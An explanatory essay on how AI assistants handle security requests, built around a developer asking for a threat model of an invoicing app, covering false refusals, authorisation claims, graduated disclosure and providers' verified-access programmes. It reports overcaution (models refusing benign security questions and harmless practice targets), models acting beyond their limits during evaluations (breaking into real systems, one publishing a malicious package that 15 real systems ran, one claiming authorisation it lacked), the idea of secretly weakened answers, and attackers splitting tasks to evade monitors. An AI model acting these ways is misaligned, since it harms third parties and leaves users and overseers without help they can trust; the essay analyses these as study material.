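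The history mattered for the ambiguous questions, which are closer to the invoicing developer's likely follow-ups. The models gave full help 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after two invented refusals, and 81.0% after two invented acceptances. In a smaller control, acceptances of an unrelated request also led to more help than refusals did. The assistant's own earlier answers contain no information about the user, so they should not affect its later ones. An honest developer who is mistakenly refused once may get less help for the rest of the conversation, and would do better to start a new one.

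Yang and colleagues coded "my server" as a claim of authorisation, separate from verified permission, but they didn't test what happens when a user adds or removes that claim. The nearest 2026 evidence on authorisation comes from office work. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 135 pairs of tasks, such as emailing a client list to a colleague. The tasks in each pair differed only in one fact about permission, which the surrounding software supplied and the user couldn't change. The model was supposed to carry out one task and refuse the other.

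When the software withheld reliable evidence of permission, the models handled both authorised and unauthorised requests correctly 5.8% of the time, which is just random variation. With that evidence, they managed 49%, but nearly all of the gain came from refusing unauthorised requests. They still failed about 37% of the authorised ones, much as they had before. The reason they gave most often was that the data was sensitive, though some failures had other causes, such as running out of turns. If the same is true of security work, vouching for a user will help less than the designers of such systems expect unless training also teaches models to act on it.

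In Irregular's paired requests, described earlier, three models made the opposite mistake, refusing or complying depending only on how the request opened. The experts who rated the action for Linder and colleagues also thought it could cause moderate harm and needed little skill, and their ratings were the same for both versions. The evidence is a single pair, with the models unnamed and no count of repeated trials, so it shows that an opening sentence can change the decision, but not how often it does.

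A few words can still justify a different answer if they change the requested action. In another of their pairs, the user wants to make a program start automatically, first on a Windows computer and then on a piece of network equipment. The experts considered the second request riskier because fewer legitimate users want it and the equipment is worse at detecting intruders. For the invoicing app, changing "my app" to "my client's app" doesn't change the threat model, but replacing "which logs should I keep?" with "how do I keep this out of the logs?" changes what the developer is asking for.

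### When the surroundings contradict the story

An assistant with tools can compare what people tell it with what it finds, but it may not do so. During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of several organisations while playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

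Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its later assessment of four incidents attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

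In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1%. When replays from the point where the model committed to its plan included stronger evidence of a real target, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

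Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. In replays of that run, the model took some action against the company's site 69% of the time, often just reading pages. The rate was 67% when the researchers added a registration record showing an established business, 23% when they added a banner prohibiting access, and zero when they added a firm note from the people running the test. Evidence about permission therefore affected this model's behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had.

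These are a handful of runs, with explicit instructions to attack and without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In that version, though, a model that believed it was in a simulation was correct.

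Jones and colleagues found a related weakness in eight models from several companies. The agents mostly relied on how the request described the target, without checking the target itself. Three of the models refused every task on a harmless practice server because its address looked like that of a real website. The researchers also ran 800 trials in which the right response was to inspect the target, discover that it was real, and refuse, and the agents did so in 18 of them.

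Suppose the invoicing developer asks an agent to try out the payment notifications and says, "This is only the test copy." The agent finds the payment company's live key in the settings and 3,000 plausible names in the database. There may be an innocent explanation, since developers do copy live data into test systems. But if the agent wrongly trusts the developer's description, real clients could receive false receipts, whereas pausing to check delays the developer by a minute. Before doing anything with outside effects, the agent should stop and ask a specific question, such as "The settings contain a live payment key. Is this the live database?" The answer also belongs in the threat model, because live data in a test copy is itself a weakness.

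Whoever controls the computer can also fake what the agent sees on it. A liar has no reason to plant evidence against their own story, so the agent should give more weight to evidence that contradicts the story than to evidence that supports it.

The assistant may also need to be reminded of limits set earlier. When Anthropic added a message to the Mythos 5 run limiting the model to the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time three turns later. A developer who says "don't touch the live site" at the start of a long session shouldn't assume the assistant will follow that instruction as reliably an hour later.

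### Harmless requests that add up

The hardest signal to read is a series of requests that are each acceptable on their own. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, records that the people behind the 2025 espionage campaign broke their attacks into separate tasks, which Claude Code then carried out against about 30 organisations. Linder and colleagues point out that this could have happened without a misjudgement of any single request.

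*Magnet* (2026) describes an attacker who splits an objective into parts and gives each part to a fresh conversation with no information from the others, so no single conversation contains the whole attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that an attacker can mix the parts with unrelated, innocent requests. The paper calls messages "contextually harmful" if they do harm only in combination with others.

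The earlier rule doesn't cover this because it weighs the uplift of each answer separately. If an attack needs five pieces of information, the first four may be useless without the fifth.

But honest developers also work in pieces. The invoicing developer might ask about logins on Monday, about share links on Tuesday and about payment notifications on Wednesday. By then the assistant has written most of a threat model, which it would have provided on Monday if asked for it all at once. This suggests that the assistant should consider whether it would have given the combined answer in reply to a single request. If so, the order of the questions doesn't matter. If not, it should treat the request that completes the set as it would have treated the whole, even if that request looks minor.

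The assistant should apply the test when the developer loses interest in fixes, narrows the questions to one weakness on one live site, or starts asking what the logs would record. One of these changes isn't enough to justify a refusal, because each can be innocent. For example, a developer might want to know whether their own monitoring would detect a break-in. All three together, ending in a request for working attack code, would justify refusing.

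Current models react to a gradual build-up, though not very precisely. In another part of their study, Yang and colleagues asked for an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited proof of concept, then requested another proof of concept. Models fully helped with 74.2% of direct requests, but with only 57.2% after the build-up. Full answers to high-risk questions fell from 102 out of 200 to 64, which is an improvement, but those to benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 72 full answers out of 75 to 37, while two of the three GPT-5.6 models became more helpful. Many of the new refusals mentioned the earlier conversation. Part of the drop may have occurred because the final request asked for a proof of concept, which the original question often hadn't.

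A monitor can also react too soon. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives credit for an alarm only within a certain window, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everyone at the first mention of a login page. For the invoicing developer, an alarm on Monday would be a false refusal, whatever the developer asked later in the week. If each day's questions arrive in a new chat and the assistant has no memory of earlier chats, only the provider can connect them.

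## How much detail to give

Graduated disclosure means choosing how much detail to give based on the answer's risk and benefit. For example, an assistant might explain at length how to repair a weakness but say little about how to exploit it.

In a graduated answer, the assistant covers every topic the developer raised and varies only the depth. For the invoicing app's share links, it explains that strangers might guess short links or find old ones. It describes exactly how to generate links, when they should expire and how a freelancer can cancel one, but it doesn't include a program that guesses links.

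In a partial refusal, the assistant might discuss logins and uploads but decline to discuss share links, so the developer learns nothing about them. A vague answer, such as "make sure your links are secure", mentions the topic but explains neither the attack nor the fix. This does little to hinder an attacker and gives the developer almost no useful information.

Secretly weakening a threat model is worse than refusing to write one. The assistant might leave out the most serious threat, or suggest a fix it has reason to think inadequate, and present the result as its best work. A developer who gets a refusal knows to look for help elsewhere, but one who gets the weakened version may put the app online.

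OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model lies by omission when it deliberately withholds something that would change the user's picture of the truth, and considers this worse than an open refusal. If the model can't answer in full, OpenAI wants it to explain briefly why and then help as far as it can. OpenAI makes an exception for hazards. In its example, a user describes mixing specific chemicals in a specific order and asks whether the procedure has any known application, hoping to confirm the recipe for a weapon. OpenAI wants the model to reply that it isn't aware of any, because a refusal would confirm the guess. This exception doesn't apply to the invoicing app, because declining to write an exploit for the upload form confirms only that upload forms can be weak, which the developer already knows from the threat model.

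A provider can also weaken answers by sending requests to a less capable model. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes what appears to be a company notice about security checks that had rerouted some users away from that model. OpenAI planned to notify these users in its coding tools. Without a notification, a developer might take a weaker model's short list of threats as a sign that the app is safe.

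### Irregular's five dimensions

To adjust detail to risk and benefit, a provider needs a way to estimate both. Linder and colleagues found that current models do this badly. Three leading models refused to help collect posts from a website with anti-bot protection, but agreed to the request, described earlier, to copy password files and clear the logs. The researchers propose rating each request on five dimensions. The last column of the table gives a plausible rating for the invoicing developer's original message, which is not one of the researchers' examples.

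| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest and highest levels | The invoicing threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | None or almost none; full or near-full automation | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile | Negligible or none; critical to catastrophic | Low |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert; expert with ten or more years' experience | One to three years' experience |
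| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible; essential | Significant |
| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often honest people make such requests | Extremely rare; extremely common | Quite common |

An answer's contribution to an attack depends on how much work the attacker still has to do, which may differ from the number of steps left. If an answer could help with several attacks, the experts rate it by the attack it would advance most. Risk includes how far the harm could spread, how soon it would start, whether anyone would notice, and whether the victim could undo it.

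Technical complexity is a reason both to refuse and to answer, because an answer that takes ten years' experience to write helps an unskilled attacker a lot, but helps a developer who can't afford a consultant just as much. The frequency of a request mainly shows how many honest people a refusal would inconvenience. Linder and colleagues consider a rare request only a weak sign of bad intent, because administrators do some legitimate jobs only once a year.

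### Four requests about one codebase

Linder and colleagues illustrate contribution with four requests a user might make to a model about the same private code. The first is to check for syntax errors and unused imports. The second is to look for common flaws, using OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks for web applications. The third adds writing an exploit for each flaw, and the fourth adds finding targets on the internet and running the exploits against them.

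The researchers sketch three policies that a provider could build from the ratings, but they don't recommend any of them. Under the strict policy, the assistant helps only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two policies use all five dimensions, and one is more permissive than the other. The researchers rate the four requests only for contribution, so the decisions in this table are inferences from the policies' rules and their results for similar examples.

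| Request | Contribution | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check syntax | None or almost none | Refuse, if applied literally | Help |
| Look for common flaws | Minimal | Help if the risk is low | Help |
| Also write exploits | Meaningful | Refuse | Probably help, unless the risk is high |
| Also find targets and attack them | Full or near-full | Refuse | Almost certainly refuse |

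Under the strict policy, an assistant would refuse to check syntax because doing so has no defensive benefit. A provider would presumably apply the policy only to security requests, but it leads to bad refusals there too. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a review of a domain-name configuration and suggestions for making it safer. The experts thought this contributed nothing to an attack and had significant benefit, but the assistant would have to refuse because they rated the risk as medium. A policy based on risk, regardless of contribution, will tend to block help with important systems, which most need defending. The assistant might review the invoicing app's code when the app had 50 users but refuse once it had 40,000.

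The paper gives decisions for 11 examples, many chosen so that the policies would lead to different decisions. The permissive policy allows help with ten, the middle one with six and the strict one with one. At medium risk, the middle policy allows meaningful help only if the benefit is significant and the request is quite common. In these examples, the decisions don't visibly depend on whether the answer requires two years' experience or ten. The strict policy refuses an example with low risk and moderate benefit, which contradicts its own rule.

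All three policies either help with a whole request or refuse all of it, so they withhold a lot of help they would otherwise give when a request has several parts. A model that refuses the third request also withholds the search for flaws, which it would have provided if the user had left out the last sentence. With graduated disclosure, it would do the search, add fixes, and say it was leaving out the exploits. Linder and colleagues mention partial answers as a possible extension.

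The researchers acknowledge other limits to the framework. The ratings are expert judgements, and the experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether extracting data from a Windows database of network accounts takes an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. Frequency ratings are especially subjective because experts base them on their experience in the places where they have worked, so the researchers want usage data instead. No software assigns the ratings yet, and each rating covers only a single request.

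The scales also look unfinished. The paper defines four or five levels for each dimension, while Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the same work, describes three. Some of the paper's examples are labeled "primary execution", which isn't among the levels it defines. The framework helps work out why two requests deserve different answers, but a provider couldn't yet put it into a product.

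### The first reply

The invoicing developer has asked for a threat model of a design, and the assistant should write one. It should begin with its assumptions, for example that the payment company handles all card numbers and that only the developer can use the admin page. The threats should come next, starting with those that could hurt the most people or lose the most money. The list might read like this:

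1. Someone gets into the admin account. One stolen password would expose every freelancer and client. Require a passkey or a second login step for admins, check admin rights on the server at every request, and log what admins do.
2. One freelancer opens another's invoices. Apps often check that a visitor has logged in but forget to check whose invoice it is. Put the ownership check in one piece of code that every page and download has to use. Add an automated test in which one account asks for another's invoice and must be turned away.
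3. A thief takes over a freelancer's account and changes the bank details, so clients pay the thief. Limit repeated login attempts, reject passwords known from leaks and offer a second login step. Ask users to log in again before they change bank details, and email them when the details change.
4. The app accepts a false or repeated payment notification. Verify the payment company's signature, compare the amount, currency and invoice number with your own records, and ignore notifications you have already processed.
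5. An uploaded file harms whoever opens it. Accept only the file types that receipts need, and check the contents as well as the name. Store files where the server can't run them, and serve them as downloads from a separate domain. This threat moves up the list if you open receipts while logged in as the admin.
6. Share links reach the wrong people. Make the links long and random, let them expire, and let freelancers cancel them. Show nothing on the page except that one invoice, and tell search engines not to index it.
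7. A fraudster opens a genuine account and sends false invoices. Confirm email addresses, limit how many invoices a new account can send, and put a "report this invoice" button on the shared page.

The assistant should add that it hasn't seen any code, so these are things to check and may not be actual faults. It can also mention what would change the order. For example, the second threat is much less likely if the developer's web framework already checks who owns each record. The assistant should ask any questions along with the list. OpenAI wants its models to attempt a task and ask for missing information at the same time, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious.

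The reply contains no working attacks. The developer didn't ask for any, so the assistant doesn't need to point out that it left them out, and a paragraph about responsible use would only make it sound suspicious of the developer.

Without the ranking, a developer working alone might spend an evening on search engines and leave the admin page with a weak password. A cautious provider might object that the ranking would show an attacker where to start, but it reflects only how much damage each threat could do. The case for adding a test to every threat, like the one in the second item, is stronger than the case for removing the ranking. The only real objection to more tests is length, and the assistant can offer the others as a follow-up.

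### When the developer pastes code

The developer now pastes in the code that displays invoices and asks for a review. The assistant notices that the code looks up an invoice by number and never checks who owns it.

The assistant should name the function and explain that it could let any logged-in user read other people's invoices. It should provide the corrected code and the two-account test, and say which files it hasn't seen. It should leave out a script for downloading everyone's invoices. If the developer asks for one, the assistant can say that it will provide only the fix and the test, because a bulk download wouldn't help with the repair.

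This reply is riskier than the first because it identifies a specific flaw, possibly in leaked code or in software that other companies run. A stricter provider might review only code it can connect to the user, but that would stop nearly all code review in ordinary chat. On the other hand, a developer who doesn't understand an attack may not bother to fix the flaw, though a sentence about the consequences is normally enough to prevent that.

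The assistant can almost never provide a precise fix without revealing the flaw. The corrected function has an extra line that checks the owner, and anyone who compares the two versions can see what was missing. Attackers already study security updates this way. The assistant could rewrite the whole function or move every page to a shared check, which may be a better repair, but someone with the original code could still work out what had changed. If the assistant deliberately disguises the fix, the developer may not understand it and may later remove it.

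Leaving out the exploit protects some apps much more than others. Once someone knows that a page doesn't check who owns an invoice, they can read a stranger's invoice within a minute. Exploiting a flaw in how a program manages memory might take a specialist days, though another AI model could now do much of that work. Describing an easily exploited flaw gives away most of the attack, so the assistant must either tell the developer about it or leave the app broken.

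### OpenAI's rule on dual-use information

A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec seems to forbid some of the detail in a threat model. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could make harm more likely. Fixes are step-by-step instructions, and a ranked list of an app's weak points is arguably a strategic insight.

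The rule's examples involve drugs, pathogens and bombs, where facts are easier to separate from instructions. A model can describe what methamphetamine is and why it's dangerous without giving quantities or temperatures. In software, the same line of code can reveal a flaw, show how to fix it and help an attacker exploit it. OpenAI sells a tool that searches code for flaws and validates them, so it can't intend the rule to prevent code review. The most sensible reading is that the model should describe the flaw factually and give full steps for repairing it, but no steps for an attack.

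Even an honest developer can't get those steps by explaining why they want them, because the rule has root authority and makes no exception for good causes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI uses explicit rules partly because a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation.

OpenAI's own products go further than a literal reading of the rule allows. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to develop exploits and restricts to vetted professionals. The model completed 95% of the requests in an internal benchmark that included bypassing logins and chaining exploits. Presumably OpenAI's more detailed policies treat such work as legitimate, but the public rule doesn't mention this.

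### Confirming the flaw on a local copy

Next, the developer asks whether the flaw is real and says a copy of the app is running on their laptop. In a plain chat, the assistant can write out the two-account test in full. The test creates two freelancers and an invoice belonging to one of them, all invented, then checks that the other freelancer can't open it. The test should fail before the repair and pass afterwards.

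The assistant should leave out features that would mainly be useful on other people's systems, such as collecting many records, working through a list of websites or avoiding the logs. It can explain this in a sentence: "I've limited this to checking one invented invoice on your own machine."

That limit is weak, since anyone can replace the laptop's address with another. A stricter provider could reasonably refuse to write proofs for software that many companies run, because one working proof might give access to hundreds of sites. But for a simple flaw, the test adds almost nothing to what the code review revealed. A looser provider might allow a more dramatic demonstration, because a contractor sometimes has to convince a client to pay for the repair. Showing that the wrong person can open a single invoice should be enough to convince most clients.

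An assistant with tools could run the test itself. Under the framework of Linder and colleagues, explaining an action and performing it can receive the same rating. They suggest adding a distinction between the two, because some organisations may want to allow advice but forbid execution.

Acting is usually riskier than advising, because no one reviews the assistant's decision before it takes effect, an agent can repeat an action thousands of times, and it may be wrong about which system it is connected to. But acting can also disclose less. An agent working in a sealed copy of the app can confirm the flaw and hand over the fix without sharing the exploit code it used as proof. Writing that code out in a chat gives the user something that may work on other systems. So for a flaw that is hard to exploit, running the test in a sealed copy may be the more cautious choice.

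OpenAI's Model Spec forbids agents from carrying out high-risk activities such as hacking unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them, but its rule on hazardous information has no such exception. This makes some sense, because an action has a particular target whose owner can agree to it, while a written exploit can be used on anyone.

OpenAI wants an agent and its user to agree on a scope before work starts. The scope must set out what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable, when the agent must stop to ask and when the scope ends. It also applies to any other agents that help with the job. For the invoicing app, the scope could allow the agent to use the copy on the laptop, invented data and the payment company's test mode, rule out all other network connections and end at six o'clock. The agent should back up the test database first so that the developer can undo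 any damage.

A scope stated only in the conversation works only if the model keeps following it. OpenAI's developer documentation therefore recommends checking each proposed tool call against the scope before it runs, and pausing for human approval if the action is ambiguous or high-risk. It also recommends separate limits on files and network access. If the reviewer is unavailable, the software should block the action. With these measures, an agent that misunderstands the developer still can't reach the live site.

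### Testing the live site

When a developer says a test worked on their laptop and asks the assistant to try it on the live site, the answer also affects the hosting company and the clients whose invoices are stored there.

The assistant should decline to send test traffic based on that message alone and say it needs a scope that names the site and the dates and follows the hosting company's rules. It should also point out that the test isn't urgent. The fault has already shown up on the laptop, so the developer should install the fix first. Meanwhile, the assistant can explain how to check the logs for signs that someone has already read other people's invoices.

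After making the repair, the developer can check it by hand, using two of their own accounts and a made-up invoice. The assistant can decline to run this check but still describe it, because the developer controls both accounts and the check uses nobody else's data.

Some models limit their help with security work even for approved users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, still refused some requests to test production systems after the company had removed its additional safeguards.

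There is a reasonable case for testing the live server, since some faults exist only there and a developer working alone may have no proper test server. If the assistant refuses, the developer may run a free scanning tool with no limits. The assistant could first confirm that the developer controls the site by asking them to place a random code on it, as search engines do. An intruder who already controlled the server could pass this check, but would have little need for the test.

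A developer who controls the site may still break the hosting company's rules by testing it, and a test can damage real records even when everyone is honest. A security product that enforces a written scope could run one narrow test with invented data. It is safer for a general chat assistant to leave testing the live site to the developer. A provider would gain very little by also withholding the manual check, since anyone can open two accounts.

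### The site belongs to a competitor

Before any test takes place, the user adds that the live site belongs to a competitor. The assistant should stop all work on that site, including interpreting results and suggesting what to try next. If it has tools, it should cancel anything still running and list any requests it has already sent.

The assistant can reply briefly: "I can't help test someone else's site without their permission. If you've found a weakness there, I suggest reporting it to the company and not exploring it further." It can offer to continue with the user's own app, if they have one. It doesn't need to lecture, and OpenAI tells its models not to be preachy when they refuse.

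A user who has the competitor's permission can still say so. For example, a company about to buy a rival may have a contract to review its software. The request then needs the same written scope as any other live test, and the assistant has more reason to insist on it because what the user first said was false.

If the user says they want to break into a competitor's site, the assistant should withhold even harmless-looking help with the plan. OpenAI's rule is to refuse when a user reveals illicit intent, even if the model would give the same information in another context. In its example, a user says they are building a bomb and asks for the volume of a sphere. OpenAI rejects a reply that declines to help with bombs but still calculates the volume. Likewise, after refusing to help attack the competitor, the assistant shouldn't describe how someone might "generally" test such a site.

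The user has now contradicted "I built this", and the pasted code may also be the competitor's, so the assistant should certainly stop reviewing it until the user explains where it came from. A stricter assistant would end all security help in the conversation for the same reasons, but refusing to discuss passkeys or safe uploads would achieve little, because the user could ask about them in a new chat and get the same answer.

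The original threat model left the competitor no worse off, since the assistant would have given it to anyone, but the code review may have done harm. If the code was the competitor's, the user now knows about a flaw that takes a minute to exploit. Graduated disclosure couldn't have prevented this, because the fix itself revealed the flaw.

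## Access that depends on checks outside the conversation

The assistant reviewed the competitor's code because nothing in the conversation showed whose it was. The company that runs the assistant can find out more by asking a customer for a passport or a company number and by watching what an account does over several months. Providers therefore base part of the decision about access on what they know about the account, instead of leaving it all to the model.

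They do this partly with system-level safeguards, which are filters or monitors outside the model that can block a request or an answer. Verified access relaxes those safeguards for users whose identity, organisation or work the provider has checked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens traffic with classifiers, and later searches past activity for misuse. The model also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

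Two people can send the same request to the same model and get different answers, depending on whether their accounts are approved. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a proof of concept for a published flaw. The model writes it if the account is approved. On an ordinary account, either a filter stops the chat and reports a "possible cybersecurity risk", or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a check for affected versions.

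### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic offered a single level of extra access until October 2026, when it introduced three. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, as it stood on 2 December. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to test them.)

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
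|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government |

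An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants must attest that they use a second login step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second step must be one that a fake login page can't capture, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys.

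Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks and company-controlled devices. An in-house team has to document its organisation's security programme, for instance with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must show its testers' skill through certifications, public work or a redacted report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm may need only one item of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.

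By default, approval covers only internal use, meaning security work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. The invoicing app would count as the developer's own product even though other people use it. A contractor who tests a client's app needs separate approval for external use. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the contractor's staff run the model and the client sees only reviewed results. Between October and December, it also began considering some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model.

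Anthropic normally retains the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and by default it requires human review of whatever its automated monitors flag. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's most advanced models can keep that exemption for internal use.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. A verified tester who says they plan to steal from the invoicing app's users therefore has no more right to help than anyone else. A threat model can still include denial-of-service attacks, since listing the threat and limiting upload sizes are not attacks.

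### Whether a threat model needs approval

The 24 October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed five things that all users could do with the company's generally available models: secure code review, threat modelling, patching known issues, finding vulnerabilities "in your own source code", and triaging security alerts. The December version says that users don't need the programme for "everyday secure development" and mentions reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts.

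The later list omits threat modelling and searching one's own code, but that alone is weak evidence of a change in policy. Anthropic rewrote most of the page between those dates, and the later list could just be a shorter set of examples. None of the three tiers includes threat modelling among the work it unlocks, and a security review is largely meant to find vulnerabilities. A developer who relies on automated searches of a large codebase might still check with Anthropic, because the October wording was a clearer promise.

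In practice, October's condition that the code be "your own" covers whatever code people say is theirs.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) noted that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing software or someone planning to break into it, the same ambiguity as in the invoicing developer's question. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered honest work, so the new programme let individuals verify their identity to reduce that friction. OpenAI also gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models.

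OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with more tiers. The highest tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it was practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it preferred objective criteria such as identity checks. By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration tests.

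The present structure dates from August, when OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the usual system-level filters on security work. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research, including writing exploits. Unlike Anthropic's Red Team Access, Daybreak Red is open to approved individuals as well as organisations.

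GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. At launch it allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got its advanced security abilities first. On 5 November, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. GPT-6 Cyber went to selected Red customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks.

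The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it is available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and through the API. The invoicing developer can therefore ask it for a threat model without joining Daybreak. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses because tests showed that it was worse at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. A question about share links isn't a high-risk request, so the adjustment shouldn't affect it, though filters do make mistakes.

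Blue expanded to more users before GPT-6.2 Astra existed, so an approved defender should ask OpenAI whether their access includes the newer model before planning work around it.

A developer can't tell from the Critical rating what they may do with the model. When Daybreak expanded, The Next Web noted that OpenAI's framework governs capability, not who gets access. Test results can also mislead. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks on a well-defended practice network, but the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warn that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

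### OpenAI's completion rates

OpenAI ran the internal benchmark of advanced security requests, mentioned earlier, on four combinations of model and access.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so the model itself would have refused nearly all of these requests. Someone with Blue access who asks for a finished exploit should still expect a refusal. The large increases came from models that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive.

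The figures don't show how these models handle a request for a threat model. OpenAI chose requests that it mostly wants a standard model to decline, so the other 98.5% aren't false refusals as refusing the invoicing developer would be. A model could answer every question about share links and still score 1.5%. The forum questions that Yang and colleagues tested are better evidence on ordinary requests, and 2026 models answered nearly all the benign ones.

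Blue may also make more difference than the table suggests. OpenAI recommends it for work such as incident response and malware analysis, where filters are more likely to be the obstacle. The test measures whether a model responds, not whether the response is any good, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests. OpenAI also doesn't describe including any requests that should be refused even when they come from an approved user, and the Scale AI study has the same gap.

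### What the checks establish

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | A real, named person applied | What they own and what they plan to do |
| Company registration and work email | The organisation exists and the applicant has an address there | Whether it owns the app under discussion |
| Running a command in a cloud account | The applicant administers that account | Whether the app runs there, and who owns its code |
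| Certifications and past test reports | The testers have relevant experience | Whether anyone has permitted the next test |
| Confirmation that every test has permission | The applicant has made a promise and can lose access for breaking it | Whether they keep it |
| Hardware key or approved network | The request probably comes from the approved user or company | Whether that user is honest |
| Retained conversations | What the user has asked for so far | What they do with the answers elsewhere |

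Most of these checks confirm the identity of a person or organisation, or control of an account, but none confirms ownership of the product. The cloud check comes closest, but it applies to the account through which the applicant will use Claude. If the invoicing app runs in the same account, the check is some evidence that the developer controls the live site, but it is no evidence about code they paste from somewhere else.

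An approved user can therefore still paste in a competitor's code and call it their own. This would break Anthropic's internal-use rule, so the company could withdraw access if it noticed. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity checks help only with the first of these.

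A provider could ask for more, for example by having the developer connect the app's code repository. That might be worthwhile for a tool that attacks live sites, though not for a threat model.

Checking the user also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its permission. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, then tested it on difficult tasks with other services nearby that were easy to break into. Riley reports that without safety instructions, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, the observed rate was zero.

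### Objections to gated access

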